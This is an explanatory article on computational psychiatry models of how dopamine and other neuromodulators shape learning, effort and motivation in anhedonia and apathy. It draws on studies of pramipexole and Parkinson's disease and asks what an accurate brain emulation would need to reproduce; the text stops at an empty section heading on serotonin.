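# Computational psychiatry models of how neuromodulators shape motivation, and what they imply for brain emulation

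## The models, their parameters and the question about brain emulation

Computational psychiatry describes psychiatric symptoms with mathematical models of how people learn and decide. A researcher typically gives volunteers a simple game, a long series of choices that earn points or money, and fits a model of learning to each person's choices. The fitted numbers are the model's parameters. If depressed volunteers have unusually low values of a parameter, their symptoms may come from an abnormality in the part of learning or choosing that the parameter describes.

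Many of these parameters have proposed counterparts among the neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how large numbers of neurons respond and learn, rather than carrying one specific message. This makes the field relevant to brain emulation, the proposal to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics. An emulation with the wrong neuromodulator settings might have a person's memories but lack their motivation.

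The approach is appealing partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so coarse. In *A Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making framework for understanding Mental Disorders*, Lee, Lee and colleagues report that major depressive disorder has 227 possible symptom combinations, and that two people with the same symptom may have different underlying disruptions. A fitted model offers a way to tell such people apart.

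The symptoms are changes in motivation. Anhedonia is the loss of interest or pleasure in things a person used to enjoy. Apathy is a weakened drive to start and keep up purposeful activity. Compulsion is repeating an act that the person would rather stop, or that no longer serves its purpose. Risk-seeking is a preference for gambles over safer options whose average reward is equal or higher.

### A model of learning and choice

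Take a game with two buttons, blue and orange. Each pays one point on some presses and nothing on others, and the player does not know the odds. The model keeps a stored value for each button, written Q, which is a running estimate of what a press pays. After a press it computes the reward prediction error, the reward received (r) minus the stored value, and adds a fraction of that error to the stored value:

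Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The fraction α is the learning rate. The stored value equals the last outcome when α is 1, and averages over roughly the last ten outcomes when α is 0.1. A high learning rate therefore makes both learning and forgetting faster.

Stored values do not yet produce a choice. For that most models use the softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities:

P(blue) = exp(βQ_blue) / [exp(βQ_blue) + exp(βQ_orange)]

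Here β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the difference in value affects the player's choice. At β = 0 the player chooses between the buttons with equal probability, and at a high β the player almost always chooses the one with the higher stored value. Some randomness is useful because a player who settles on blue after one lucky press may never find out that orange gives more reward.

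The table shows the arithmetic for three illustrative trials, with α = 0.5, β = 2 and both stored values starting at zero. The player presses blue each time and receives a point on the first two trials and nothing on the third.

| Trial | Stored value of blue before | Probability of choosing blue | Reward | Prediction error | Stored value of blue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | +1 | 0.50 |
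| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

The second point moves the stored value half as far as the first did, because the player already half expected it. After the disappointment on trial 3, the probability of another blue press falls to 0.68.

Fitting reverses this calculation. The researcher knows the choices and rewards but not α or β, so a program tries many combinations of the two parameters and keeps the one that makes the player's actual choices most probable. With α = 0.5, the probability of the three blue presses is about 0.30 if β is 2 and about 0.14 if β is 0.2, so a β of 2 fits them better.

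Three presses are far too few to distinguish a slow learner (α = 0.1, β = 2) from a fast learner who chooses more randomly (α = 0.5, β = 0.9). On the fourth trial, both would press blue with a probability of 0.58. The fast learner's probability climbed to 0.66 before dropping back, while the slow learner's rose gradually to 0.59 and then hardly changed. Telling them apart takes a long run of wins and losses.

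Models of this kind are generative, so a researcher can run them on the same task and compare the models' choices with people's. Huys, Browning and colleagues (2020), in *Advances in the computational understanding of mental illness*, count this as a main advantage over models that only describe the statistics of the data. Researchers can also change a single parameter, leave everything else alone, and see whether something like the symptom appears, which they cannot do in patients.

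### Dopamine as a prediction error

In the button game the reward follows at once. Most rewards do not, and for these the model needs a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's value shrinks for each step of delay. The value of a moment, V(t), is then the expected sum of the rewards to come, each shrunk according to its distance, and the prediction error becomes:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

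The prediction error is the reward received, plus the discounted value now expected, minus the value expected a moment ago. Good news raises the expected value, so it can produce a positive error before any reward arrives. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought the method that uses this error, temporal-difference learning, into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. Engineers also use it to train machines.

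The link to dopamine came from recordings of single neurons in alert monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed experiments in which a monkey learned to get a drop of fruit juice by touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst followed the light instead. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its resting rate at the time the juice was due.

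The equation yields all of these responses. In this example, which again uses illustrative numbers, γ is 1 and the juice is worth 1. Before training, the monkey expects nothing, so the juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. After training, the light raises the expected value from 0 to 1 before any juice arrives, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. The juice then gives an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and its absence gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

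The burst disappeared after training, even though the monkey got the same drop of juice as before. A neuron that signalled the pleasantness of juice should have responded both times. The burst also depended on timing, and came back when experimenters delivered a fully predicted drop half a second early or late.

This evidence is strong but covers only a narrow range of situations. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of saline in the mouth did not produce the burst. It is also not obvious how dopamine neurons could signal how bad an outcome is. In *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022) point out that these neurons fire only about four times a second at rest, so their firing may not be able to drop far enough to distinguish a mild loss from a disaster. They also report that recordings in humans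 suggest a reward prediction error but do not yet establish that it is the temporal-difference kind.

Schultz and colleagues raised a further limit themselves. The dopamine signal is a single quantity that represents whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, but not what the reward was. An animal that relied on this signal alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Something else in the brain must therefore determine what counts as a reward.

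### Doya's four assignments

If dopamine carries the prediction error, other neuromodulators might control the model's settings. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya suggested this in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999) and developed the idea in a 2002 paper that became the standard reference. He observed that engineers have to tune a learning machine's learning rate and similar settings by trial and error for each new task, whereas even primitive animals adjust to a new environment without help. The brain must therefore have some way of tuning itself.

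The neuromodulators looked suited to broadcasting a single number across the brain, because the neurons that make them sit in small clusters deep inside it and send fibres to most of the rest. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, course notes from Doya's institute in Okinawa, gives the 2002 assignments and the effects of each setting.

| Neuromodulator | Quantity in the model | When it is low | When it is high |
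|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error (δ) | Outcome worse than expected; stored value falls | Outcome better than expected; stored value rises |
| Serotonin | Discount factor (γ) | Short-sighted, impulsive choice | Distant rewards count, but learning to predict them takes longer |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature (β) | Near-random choice, more exploration | Choice sticks to the best known option |
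| Acetylcholine | Learning rate (α) | Slow learning, stable memory | Fast learning, fast forgetting |

Doya applied the scheme to psychiatry at the outset, writing that many mental disorders result from the "runaway" of learning systems. The scheme is a hypothesis, and later experiments have supported some parts of it better than others. It appeals to psychiatry because it would let a clinician infer a parameter from a patient's pattern of choices, then link that parameter to a chemical that drugs can alter.

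### What an emulation would have to get right

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap from which most later discussion starts, distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A system has an internal state, a rule that updates the state from one moment to the next, and outputs that depend on the state. A simulation has to match the outputs within some tolerance, while an emulation must also follow the same update rule, so that it mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce the outputs, at some suitable level of description.

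*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate that person's style and opinions. If someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

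Memory is the natural test in that example, and it is also prominent in the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom ask that an emulation of a particular individual produce correct internal and behavioural responses and retain "most memories and skills". They do not list motives separately. Correct responses would presumably include motivated ones, but someone would have to test for them, and an hour's conversation is a better test of what a person remembers than of whether they will be motivated to get up the next morning.

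The basic model shows how the two could come apart. Suppose a person has learned a value of 0.8 for visiting a friend and 0.2 for staying in, and chooses with an inverse temperature of 5. They go 95 per cent of the time. Now copy both stored values exactly, but let reward sensitivity, the factor by which an outcome is multiplied before it is learned from or weighed, fall to a tenth of its former level when the copy weighs the options. The copy goes 57 per cent of the time. It could still report correctly which option has been better in the past. (The figures are illustrative arithmetic, and the clean division between stored values and settings is a feature of the model which brain tissue may not share.)

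Such an error would be easy to make, because current brain models still mostly leave out neuromodulation, and it could be hard to notice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation might tolerate errors smaller than the brain's own noise, since its behaviour would be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. That seems right for a single decision. But over a thousand decisions, a setting that is slightly wrong in the same direction every time would not average out the way noise tends to.

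To get from the psychiatric models to a conclusion about what an emulated person would want, one needs four premises:

1. Changing the parameter reproduces the symptom.
2. The parameter corresponds to something that a neuromodulator does.
3. An error in the emulation would change that same thing.
4. The result is a change in the person's values.

Simulation can support the first premise by showing, for example, that a low learning rate can produce a symptom, but that does not show that a patient with the symptom has a low learning rate. Huys and colleagues argue that illness can even arise from what a brain has previously learned, with nothing else wrong in its neurons. In an emulation, the fault would then be in the stored values, not the settings.

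The second and third premises have to connect two kinds of parameter. A learning rate is an algorithmic parameter, a quantity in a model of behaviour. Receptor density and the speed of dopamine uptake are biophysical parameters, properties of tissue that a detailed emulation would represent. If no neuromodulator does what the learning rate does in the model, a fitted learning rate may still describe an emulation's odd behaviour quite well, but it will not identify the faulty component. Even a sound link between dopamine and some parameter is of little use if realistic emulation errors affect dopamine in some other way, or alter several parameters at once.

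The last premise is partly philosophical. Huys and colleagues observe that an imbalance in how dopamine shapes learning from good and bad outcomes can show up as pathological gambling or as tenacity through repeated setbacks, and that whether it is a problem depends partly on the goals the person starts with. That description treats goals as separate from the parameter, so an emulation error could alter the parameter and leave the goals intact. The distinction can be hard to apply, as with the copy that visits its friend only 57 per cent of the time. If its reward sensitivity has fallen, it seems natural to say that it wants the visit less. But a tenfold fall in inverse temperature gives exactly the same 57 per cent, and in that case it seems more natural to say that the copy wants the visit as much as ever but chooses carelessly.

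## Reward sensitivity and learning rate in anhedonia

A person with anhedonia might get less out of each reward, or might be slow to learn what is rewarding. The learning rate already covers slow learning. For a weaker effect of reward, the learning rule needs reward sensitivity, written ρ:

Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

Because ρ multiplies only the reward while α multiplies the whole prediction error, ρ changes where a stored value settles and α changes only how quickly it gets there. If a button gives one point with probability p, for example, its stored value settles around ρp.

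Suppose β is 1, ρ is 5, and the two buttons pay on 80 and 20 per cent of presses. Their stored values start at zero and settle at 4 and 1, and the player ends up choosing the better button 95 per cent of the time. If ρ is halved, the values settle at 2 and 0.5, and the player ends up choosing the better button 82 per cent of the time. If α is halved instead, from 0.2 to 0.1, the player still reaches 95 per cent but takes longer to get there. The table follows the three players. Its figures are illustrative and assume that both buttons get the same number of updates and that each update uses the button's average payout, which removes the effect of luck.

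| Updates of each button | Original player (ρ = 5, α = 0.2) | Half the reward sensitivity | Half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| 10 | 94% | 79% | 88% |
| 30 | 95% | 82% | 95% |

After three updates, the slow learner and the reward-insensitive player are almost indistinguishable. After thirty, the slow learner has caught up with the unimpaired player, but the reward-insensitive player never will. A task meant to separate the two parameters therefore has to continue until learning levels off.

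### Why choices cannot separate reward sensitivity from inverse temperature

Separating reward sensitivity from inverse temperature is much harder. For the copy that visits its friend, a tenfold fall in either one gave the same 57 per cent, and the same thing happens with any other numbers. Let q = Q/ρ, which is the stored value measured in units of the person's own reward. Dividing the learning rule by ρ gives

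q ← q + α(r − q)

and ρ has disappeared. The softmax rule uses only β times the difference between the stored values, which is now

β(Q_blue − Q_orange) = βρ(q_blue − q_orange)

If the stored values start at zero, so does q, and ρ and β affect choice only through their product. Given the same history of wins and losses, someone with ρ = 5 and β = 1 is just as likely to press blue as someone with ρ = 1 and β = 5.

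More trials can separate a slow learner from a fast, careless one, but they cannot separate reward sensitivity from inverse temperature. These two parameters are not separately identifiable, because even in principle the data could not single out one pair of values. A starting value other than zero would make them identifiable, but only if the researcher knew what it was. In practice, the researcher fixes one of the two parameters, usually at 1, and the estimate of the other reflects both. Whether a paper reports a low reward sensitivity or a low inverse temperature can therefore be partly a matter of convention.

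### The 2013 reanalysis

*Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) examined whether anhedonia goes with a low reward sensitivity or a low learning rate. It reanalysed six experiments that used the same task, covering 313 people and 392 sessions. In the task, a cartoon face appears without a mouth, then a mouth 13 or 11.5 millimetres long flashes up for a tenth of a second. The participant presses a key to report whether it was the long or the short one. Correct answers earn money 75 per cent of the time for one length and 30 per cent of the time for the other, but participants are not told this. Because the mouths are hard to tell apart, people who are unsure tend to favour the answer that is rewarded more often. A weak bias towards that answer suggests that the rewards have had little effect on them.

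The experiments included people with current or past depression, people with stable bipolar disorder, volunteers under threat of an electric shock, and volunteers who took a drug or a placebo. The researchers fitted a version of the learning rule above, with extra terms to account for participants following the instructions and being unsure which mouth had appeared.

Among the 255 participants with complete questionnaires, those who reported more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity (p = 0.005 after correction for multiple comparisons). The researchers found no relation between anhedonia and the learning rate. During fitting, a change in one parameter can partly offset a change in the other, so they simulated all the sessions 70 times and analysed the simulated data in the same way. The median p-value was 0.04 for reward sensitivity and 0.71 for the learning rate, which suggests that the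 fitting procedure did not create the pattern.

Volunteers took a single 0.5-milligram dose of pramipexole, a Parkinson's drug that activates dopamine receptors. The researchers assumed that such a low dose acts mainly on the receptors through which dopamine neurons restrain their own activity, and so makes dopamine bursts smaller. Smaller bursts would signal smaller prediction errors, and halving every prediction error has the same effect on learning as halving the learning rate, because the learning rule multiplies the two. Consistent with this, a lower learning rate explained the drug's effect on the volunteers' choices better than a lower reward sensitivity did.

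If this contrast holds, anhedonia does not result simply from a weaker dopamine signal. In the model, an emulation whose dopamine bursts were half the proper size would learn more slowly but eventually choose much as the original person did. If the emulation instead gave rewards the wrong weight before computing the prediction error, the effect would be lasting.

The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak. The pramipexole result comes from one experiment with 24 people. In comparisons between groups, a difference in reward sensitivity explained depression better than a difference in learning rate did, but neither clearly outperformed a model with no group difference. Researchers have since found that a later version of the task measures reward sensitivity poorly. Huys and colleagues point out that inverse temperature can replace reward sensitivity exactly in their model, so the anhedonic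 participants may have valued the money as much as anyone else but chosen less consistently.

### What later studies found

*Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined 27 studies with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of whom had a mood or anxiety disorder. Pooling the published parameters in the usual way showed a clear difference only in inverse temperature, which was about 0.2 standard deviations lower in patients. This is broadly compatible with the 2013 result, since lower reward sensitivity could produce the same estimate.

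No parameter appeared in all 27 studies, so Pike and Robinson also tried a new method. They used the model that each study had fitted to each participant to simulate that participant's choices on five new tasks, then fitted a common set of models to the simulated choices. With this method, the difference in inverse temperature almost vanished. Patients seemed to learn more from punishments, by 0.107 standard deviations, and very slightly less from rewards. Pike and Robinson tentatively conclude that how people learn from outcomes may matter more than how much they like or dislike them.

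The 95 per cent confidence interval for the punishment result runs from 0.107 to 0.108, which looks too precise for 27 studies. It is narrow because the simulations produced an enormous number of choices, and it gives little idea of how the result would change with different patients. The difference is also tiny. If the learning rates follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen patient would have a higher punishment learning rate than a randomly chosen control about 53 per cent of the time. The analysis is a weak test of the 2013 finding because it recovered differences in sensitivity poorly and compared diagnoses rather than degrees of anhedonia.

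Studies of anhedonia itself have had conflicting results. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, depressed participants with more anhedonia had a lower learning rate and a higher sensitivity to outcomes, the reverse of the 2013 pattern. The association disappeared when the analysis included people without depression. According to *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations About the Statistics*, people with more anhedonia expect the odds in a task to change less. Someone with that expectation may dismiss a surprising reward as a fluke and so look like a slow learner, even if their ability to learn is unimpaired.

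*Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* found that people with anhedonic traits learned normally in a game whose odds keep shifting. The paper contrasts this game with the mouth task, where the odds stay fixed and the main measure is bias towards the more highly rewarded answer. It cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Halahakoon and colleagues in which depressed people differed from controls by 0.64 standard deviations on reward bias but only 0.35 on reinforcement learning. Rewards seem to have less influence on depressed people's choices, at least in some tasks. But a bias score cannot be used to identify which parameter is responsible, and the studies that fitted parameters have not agreed on one.

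### Learning more from bad news than from good

Another possibility is that depressed people give bad news more weight than good news. Daniel Bennett and Yael Niv propose two learning rates, α⁺ for outcomes that are better than expected and α⁻ for outcomes that are worse. In their account of depression, α⁺ falls, while α⁻ rises or stays the same.

Take a button that pays one point on half of all presses. Its stored value stops drifting when the average step up equals the average step down, which happens when α⁺(1 − Q) = α⁻Q, or

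Q = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

With equal learning rates, the value settles around the correct value of 0.5. With α⁺ = 0.1 and α⁻ = 0.3, for example, it settles around 0.25. The player has seen the same wins and losses as everyone else but values the button as if it gave rewards half as often.

The player does learn the correct value of a guaranteed reward, because once the player expects it there are no more surprises, good or bad. This player will therefore come to prefer a guaranteed 0.4 points to a gamble worth 0.5 on average. Low reward sensitivity shrinks every value by the same proportion, so it weakens the player's preference without changing which option is the favourite. An emulation with the wrong balance between α⁺ and α⁻ could end up preferring different things from the original person.

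Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, review evidence that depressed people are more averse to risk, both in questionnaires and in laboratory tasks. They also suggest where the imbalance might come from. In rodents, prolonged mild stress silences some of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, while neighbouring neurons keep firing much as before. At first sight this does not explain depression very well, because fewer active neurons should weaken the dip in dopamine after a disappointment, and depressed people should therefore learn less from bad outcomes. In many studies, however, their learning from bad outcomes was normal, or even stronger than in controls.

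The proposed solution depends on dopamine neurons carrying different signals. Recordings suggest that some respond more steeply to good surprises and others to bad ones, so each neuron has its own estimate, some more optimistic than others. Together, the estimates form a distributional code, which represents the whole range of possible rewards. Suppose three neurons learn about the half-and-half button with α⁺ and α⁻ in the ratios 1:3, 1:1 and 3:1. Their estimates settle at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.5. If stress silences the most optimistic neuron, the average falls to 0.375.

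Botvinick and colleagues ran simulations in which losing the optimistic dopamine neurons produced low estimates of value, weaker responses to reward and an aversion to risk. They present no new experimental data, and they describe the idea that depression mainly silences these neurons as the most speculative part of the theory. The idea is plausible because some evidence suggests that optimistic and pessimistic neurons differ biologically, but nobody has shown this selective silencing in depressed people. If it does occur, an emulation would need the right mixture of active dopamine neurons as well as the right amount of dopamine.

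### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure of getting a reward, from wanting, the motivation to pursue it. Someone may enjoy a concert that a friend dragged them to, yet never buy a ticket themselves. Dopamine appears to matter more for wanting, and the brain's own opioids more for liking.

The distinction between liking and wanting makes the 2013 result harder to interpret. The anhedonia questionnaire asked people about their ability to feel pleasure, which is close to liking, but the researchers estimated reward sensitivity from choices, which reflect wanting. Huys and colleagues suggest that liking affects wanting, because a reward that is enjoyed less when it arrives adds less to the stored value that guides later choices. If so, opioid drugs should change reward sensitivity more than they change the learning rate, which researchers could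 test.

Some evidence counts against this suggestion. Huys and colleagues acknowledge that several studies found no relation between anhedonia scores and how pleasant people found a sugar solution. In another study, depressed people reacted more positively than others to good events in their daily lives. Bennett and Niv's proposal avoids this problem because it allows that a person could enjoy each reward as much as ever and still expect too little from the next one.

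If dopamine mainly affects wanting, an emulation with an error in its dopamine model might truthfully report enjoying everything the original person enjoyed, but make little effort to get any of it.

### Pramipexole as a treatment for depression

Although a low dose of pramipexole seemed to slow learning in a 2013 paper, higher doses taken over several weeks can relieve depression. The best evidence comes from the PAX-D trial, published as *Pramipexole augmentation for the acute phase of treatment-resistant, unipolar depression* (2025). Doctors in England added pramipexole or a placebo to the antidepressants of 150 people whose depression had not responded well to treatment. By week 12 the average pramipexole dose was 2.3 milligrams a day. Scores on a 27-point symptom questionnaire started at about 16 in both groups and fell by 6.4 points with pramipexole and 2.4 with placebo. Fifteen of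 the 75 people on pramipexole stopped taking it because of side effects, compared with four of 75 on placebo.

This is a substantial benefit, but it does not show which parameter changed. The questionnaire covers nine symptoms of depression, so the total can fall without any improvement in motivation. Even if motivation did improve, the cause could be a higher reward sensitivity, a higher inverse temperature or a better balance between α⁺ and α⁻. A treatment could also work without correcting the original fault, since raising one parameter can compensate for a low value of another.

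In the trial's protocol, *PAX-D*, Au-Yeung, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) planned to test patients on a learning task before treatment and again at weeks 2 and 12, and to examine whether changes in reward sensitivity accounted for the improvement in symptoms. In the task, patients choose between shapes that win points 70 or 30 per cent of the time. A patient who is more sensitive to reward should choose the better shape more consistently towards the end of each block. But a higher inverse temperature would have the same effect, so this task could not separate the two either.

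Brain imaging may be able to distinguish changes in reward sensitivity from changes in inverse temperature. In *Pramipexole Enhances Reward Learning by Preserving Value Estimates*, Halahakoon, Kaltenboeck and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers up to 1 milligram of pramipexole a day, or a placebo, for two weeks. Those on the drug became better at choosing the option that won more often, but no better at avoiding losses. Besides changes in reward sensitivity and inverse temperature, the researchers considered whether the drug slows the normal fading of stored values over time.

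These three explanations predict the same choices but different brain activity. Higher reward sensitivity should increase both the expectation of a win and the prediction error when it arrives. Inverse temperature affects only the choice, so it should change neither. If values fade more slowly, the expectation should grow but the prediction error should shrink, because the win is less of a surprise. In the volunteers on pramipexole, one frontal region responded more strongly while they expected a win and another responded less to prediction errors. Slower fading best explains this pattern, but the basic model has no parameter for it. The participants were not depressed and took less than half the PAX-D dose, so the drug may work differently in patients.

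Pramipexole might also make people more willing to exert themselves. Psychiatric Times' *Repurposing Dopamine Agonist Pramipexole for Disabling Anhedonia* (2026) describes a Swedish trial in which 85 people with marked anhedonia took pramipexole or a placebo for nine weeks. Over the whole period, anhedonia improved more in those on the drug. They also did more light physical activity, measured by wearable motion sensors, although the difference was no longer statistically significant at week nine, when fewer people were wearing the sensors. They may have moved more because rewards mattered more to them or because effort deterred them less.

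## Effort cost, response speed and apathy

The model of learning and choice described so far compares the rewards of actions but ignores the effort they take. Someone who expects to enjoy a walk may still stay on the sofa because walking takes effort. A model that weighs effort against reward can represent apathy, in which people do less on their own initiative than they used to.

Apathy is easy to confuse with anhedonia, fatigue and slowed movement, but each can affect something like phoning friends differently. A person with anhedonia no longer looks forward to the calls or enjoys them. A person with fatigue wants to call but feels too exhausted, and a person with slowed movement still calls but takes longer to dial. An apathetic person may be happy to talk when a friend rings, yet never start a call. Many patients have more than one of these problems, and apathy and anhedonia in particular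 overlap.

Much of the evidence on apathy comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons and slows movement. *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson's disease through a value-based decision-making lens* (Le Heron, Morris and Manohar, 2025) estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of patients have apathy, which sometimes appears before the movement symptoms. The disease is useful to researchers because they can test the same patient with and without dopamine drugs.

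### Choosing how fast to act

Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, proposed a model in which an animal chooses how quickly to act as well as what to do. Acting quickly takes more effort, but acting slowly delays every reward that comes afterwards. If an action takes τ seconds, its effort cost is C/τ, where C is larger for more demanding actions. Meanwhile the animal forgoes rewards at the average rate it has been earning them, R, so the delay costs τR:

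total cost = C/τ + τR

The best delay is the one at which waiting slightly longer would save exactly as much effort as it lost in reward. Setting the slope of the total cost to zero gives −C/τ² + R = 0, and therefore

τ = √(C/R)

For example, if C is 4 and R is 1, the best delay is 2 seconds. If the brain signals R at a quarter of its true level, the delay becomes √(4/0.25), or 4 seconds. Effort falls from 2 to 1, but forgone reward rises from 2 to 4. Because the same R applies to everything the animal does, all its actions slow down.

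Niv and colleagues link R to tonic dopamine, the background level of dopamine as opposed to its short bursts. Averaging the bursts over time could produce this signal. In the juice experiment, each drop produces a total prediction error of 1, whether the burst comes at the juice or at the light, so the average error per minute equals the average reward per minute. *Safety out of control* makes the same argument in general form, but adds that the brain may control background dopamine partly independently of the bursts. If the brain does not do this, an emulation whose bursts were half the proper size would learn more slowly and take about 1.4 times as long over each action.

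The evidence is mixed on whether dopamine affects vigour through the value of forgone rewards. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when they had recently been earning more, and this effect was stronger in volunteers who had taken L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine. But another experiment in healthy volunteers, *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), found that changing dopamine altered vigour without acting through the value of forgone rewards.

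Speed alone cannot show whether a slow response reflects a higher C or a lower R, because they affect the delay only through their ratio. Multiplying C by four doubles the delay, and so does dividing R by four. Models of Parkinson's disease have used both explanations. According to *Computational Modeling of Parkinson’s Disease Across Scales*, patients move as though they underestimate the cost of lost time, but related models attribute their slowness to a higher cost of effort.

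A low R also does not produce apathy by itself. With C at 4 and R at 1, the lowest total cost is 4, so an action that earns 3 points is not worth taking. When R seems to be 0.25, the lowest total cost seems to be 2, so the same action looks worthwhile. In this simple version of the model, an emulation with too low an R would be slow but, if anything, more willing to attempt hard tasks. It would get less done in a day, which an observer could easily mistake for apathy.

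### Weighing reward against effort

To study willingness, researchers offer people a reward in return for some effort and record whether they accept. In the usual model, each offer gets a score:

score = b + ρr − κe²

P(accept) = 1 / [1 + exp(−score)]

The reward on offer is r and the effort required is e. As before, ρ is reward sensitivity. The effort sensitivity, κ, determines how much effort counts against an offer. Because e is squared, each extra step of effort counts more than the one before. The acceptance bias, b, is a tendency to accept offers regardless of their reward or effort.

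A person can come to refuse the same offer for three different reasons. The table uses illustrative figures, starting with someone whose ρ is 1, κ is 1 and b is −2, and then either halving ρ, doubling κ or lowering b to −6.

| Offer | Original person | Half the reward sensitivity | Twice the effort sensitivity | Lower acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points for effort 2 | 88% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
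| 8 points for effort 1 | 99% | 73% | 98% | 73% |
| 4 points for effort 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 5% |

On the first offer, the three changes have identical effects. Making the task easier restores almost normal acceptance in the person with high effort sensitivity, but not in the other two. Halving the reward from 8 points to 4 distinguishes those two. The person with the low acceptance bias almost always refuses, while the person with low reward sensitivity cares less about the drop and still accepts about a quarter of the time. A researcher therefore has to vary reward and effort independently to tell the three changes apart.

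This design also helps distinguish a fall in ρ from a lower inverse temperature. A lower inverse temperature makes choices more random, which would shrink ρ, κ and b by the same proportion rather than ρ alone. The two explanations were indistinguishable in the button game, where there was no effort to compare with reward.

### Parkinson's patients on and off medication

Le Bouc, Rigoux and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Dissection of Dopamine Motor and Motivational Functions in Humans*, tested 24 patients with and without their dopamine medication. In one task, the patients' earnings depended on how hard they squeezed a grip. In the other, they chose between an easy squeeze for a small reward and a harder squeeze for a larger one. Two separate changes in the model accounted for the effects of medication. Medication gave reward more weight in the patients' decisions, and it made their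 force build up faster regardless of the reward.

Those patients had normal levels of motivation, so the result might not apply to apathy. Le Heron, Plant and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease*, tested 39 patients, 21 of them apathetic, and 32 healthy people of similar age. Each patient did the task once on their usual medication and once after stopping it the night before. Each offer showed an apple tree with 1 to 15 apples, each worth a penny, and the force needed to win them, from 10 to 80 per cent of the person's strongest grip. Anyone who refused an offer had to wait as long as the squeeze would have taken, so refusing did not save time.

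On medication, apathetic patients accepted 10 percentage points fewer offers than other patients and 15 fewer than healthy people. Stopping medication lowered acceptance by 6 points on average. Apathetic patients mostly turned down small rewards, especially when the effort was low, whereas patients off medication turned down large rewards that required hard work. Medication helped apathetic and non-apathetic patients to a similar extent, but it did not change the apathetic patients' reluctance to work for small rewards.

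Weakness and low mood do not explain these refusals. Patients' strongest grip was the same on and off medication, and apathetic patients did not rate the squeezes as more demanding. Patients with lower mood accepted as many offers as those with better mood. Once apathetic patients accepted an offer, they squeezed as hard as anyone else, whereas medication made patients squeeze harder than they needed to, for no extra reward. Vigour and willingness therefore seem to be partly separate, as the equations suggest. However, the results do not fit the idea that low dopamine slows everything, since patients off medication tended to decide slightly faster.

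Le Heron and colleagues conclude that apathetic patients get less incentive from reward. But these patients' refusals do not look much like the effect of a low ρ, which lowers the score most when the reward is large. The apathetic patients accepted large rewards for hard work as readily as other patients did. A lower acceptance bias and a lower effort sensitivity would fit better. The lower bias would make every offer less appealing, and the lower effort sensitivity would compensate when the task was hard. The researchers also found that apathetic patients were less sensitive to effort than other patients.

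### Apathy in the general population

A large online study also points to the acceptance bias. In *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making in apathy, anhedonia, and late circadian rhythm*, Mehrhof and Nord (2025) analysed data from 958 people in Britain who played a game in which they could accept or refuse challenges worth 2 to 5 points. The easiest challenge required clicking a mouse at 30 per cent of the player's top speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest required 90 per cent for 17 seconds. Players who refused waited for the same length of time and got one point.

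People with more apathy or anhedonia had a lower acceptance bias, but neither symptom predicted reward sensitivity or effort sensitivity. The relationship was modest, with acceptance bias falling by about a tenth of its range between the lowest and highest apathy scores. In a smaller comparison, 56 people with current depression had a lower acceptance bias and lower effort sensitivity than 56 matched controls. The same combination would fit the apathetic Parkinson's patients. Several earlier studies had also linked choices about effort to apathy or anhedonia, although Mehrhof and Nord acknowledge that others did not find this link.

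A low acceptance bias is also hard to interpret, because the parameter reflects anything that affects all offers equally. Someone who finds the game dull would have a low bias, and so would someone who values every win two points less than other people. Mehrhof and Nord make a similar point about reward sensitivity, which in their model measures how much a person distinguishes between larger and smaller rewards, not how much they value rewards overall. Apathetic people might therefore value rewards less even though their fitted reward sensitivity is normal.

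The bias may also vary with the time of day. Among people who naturally stay up late, those tested in the morning had a lower acceptance bias than those tested in the evening. The researchers did not test anyone at both times, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But if the effect is real, an emulation might seem less willing than the original person only because it is in the morning phase of its daily cycle.

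### Serotonin and the cost of effort

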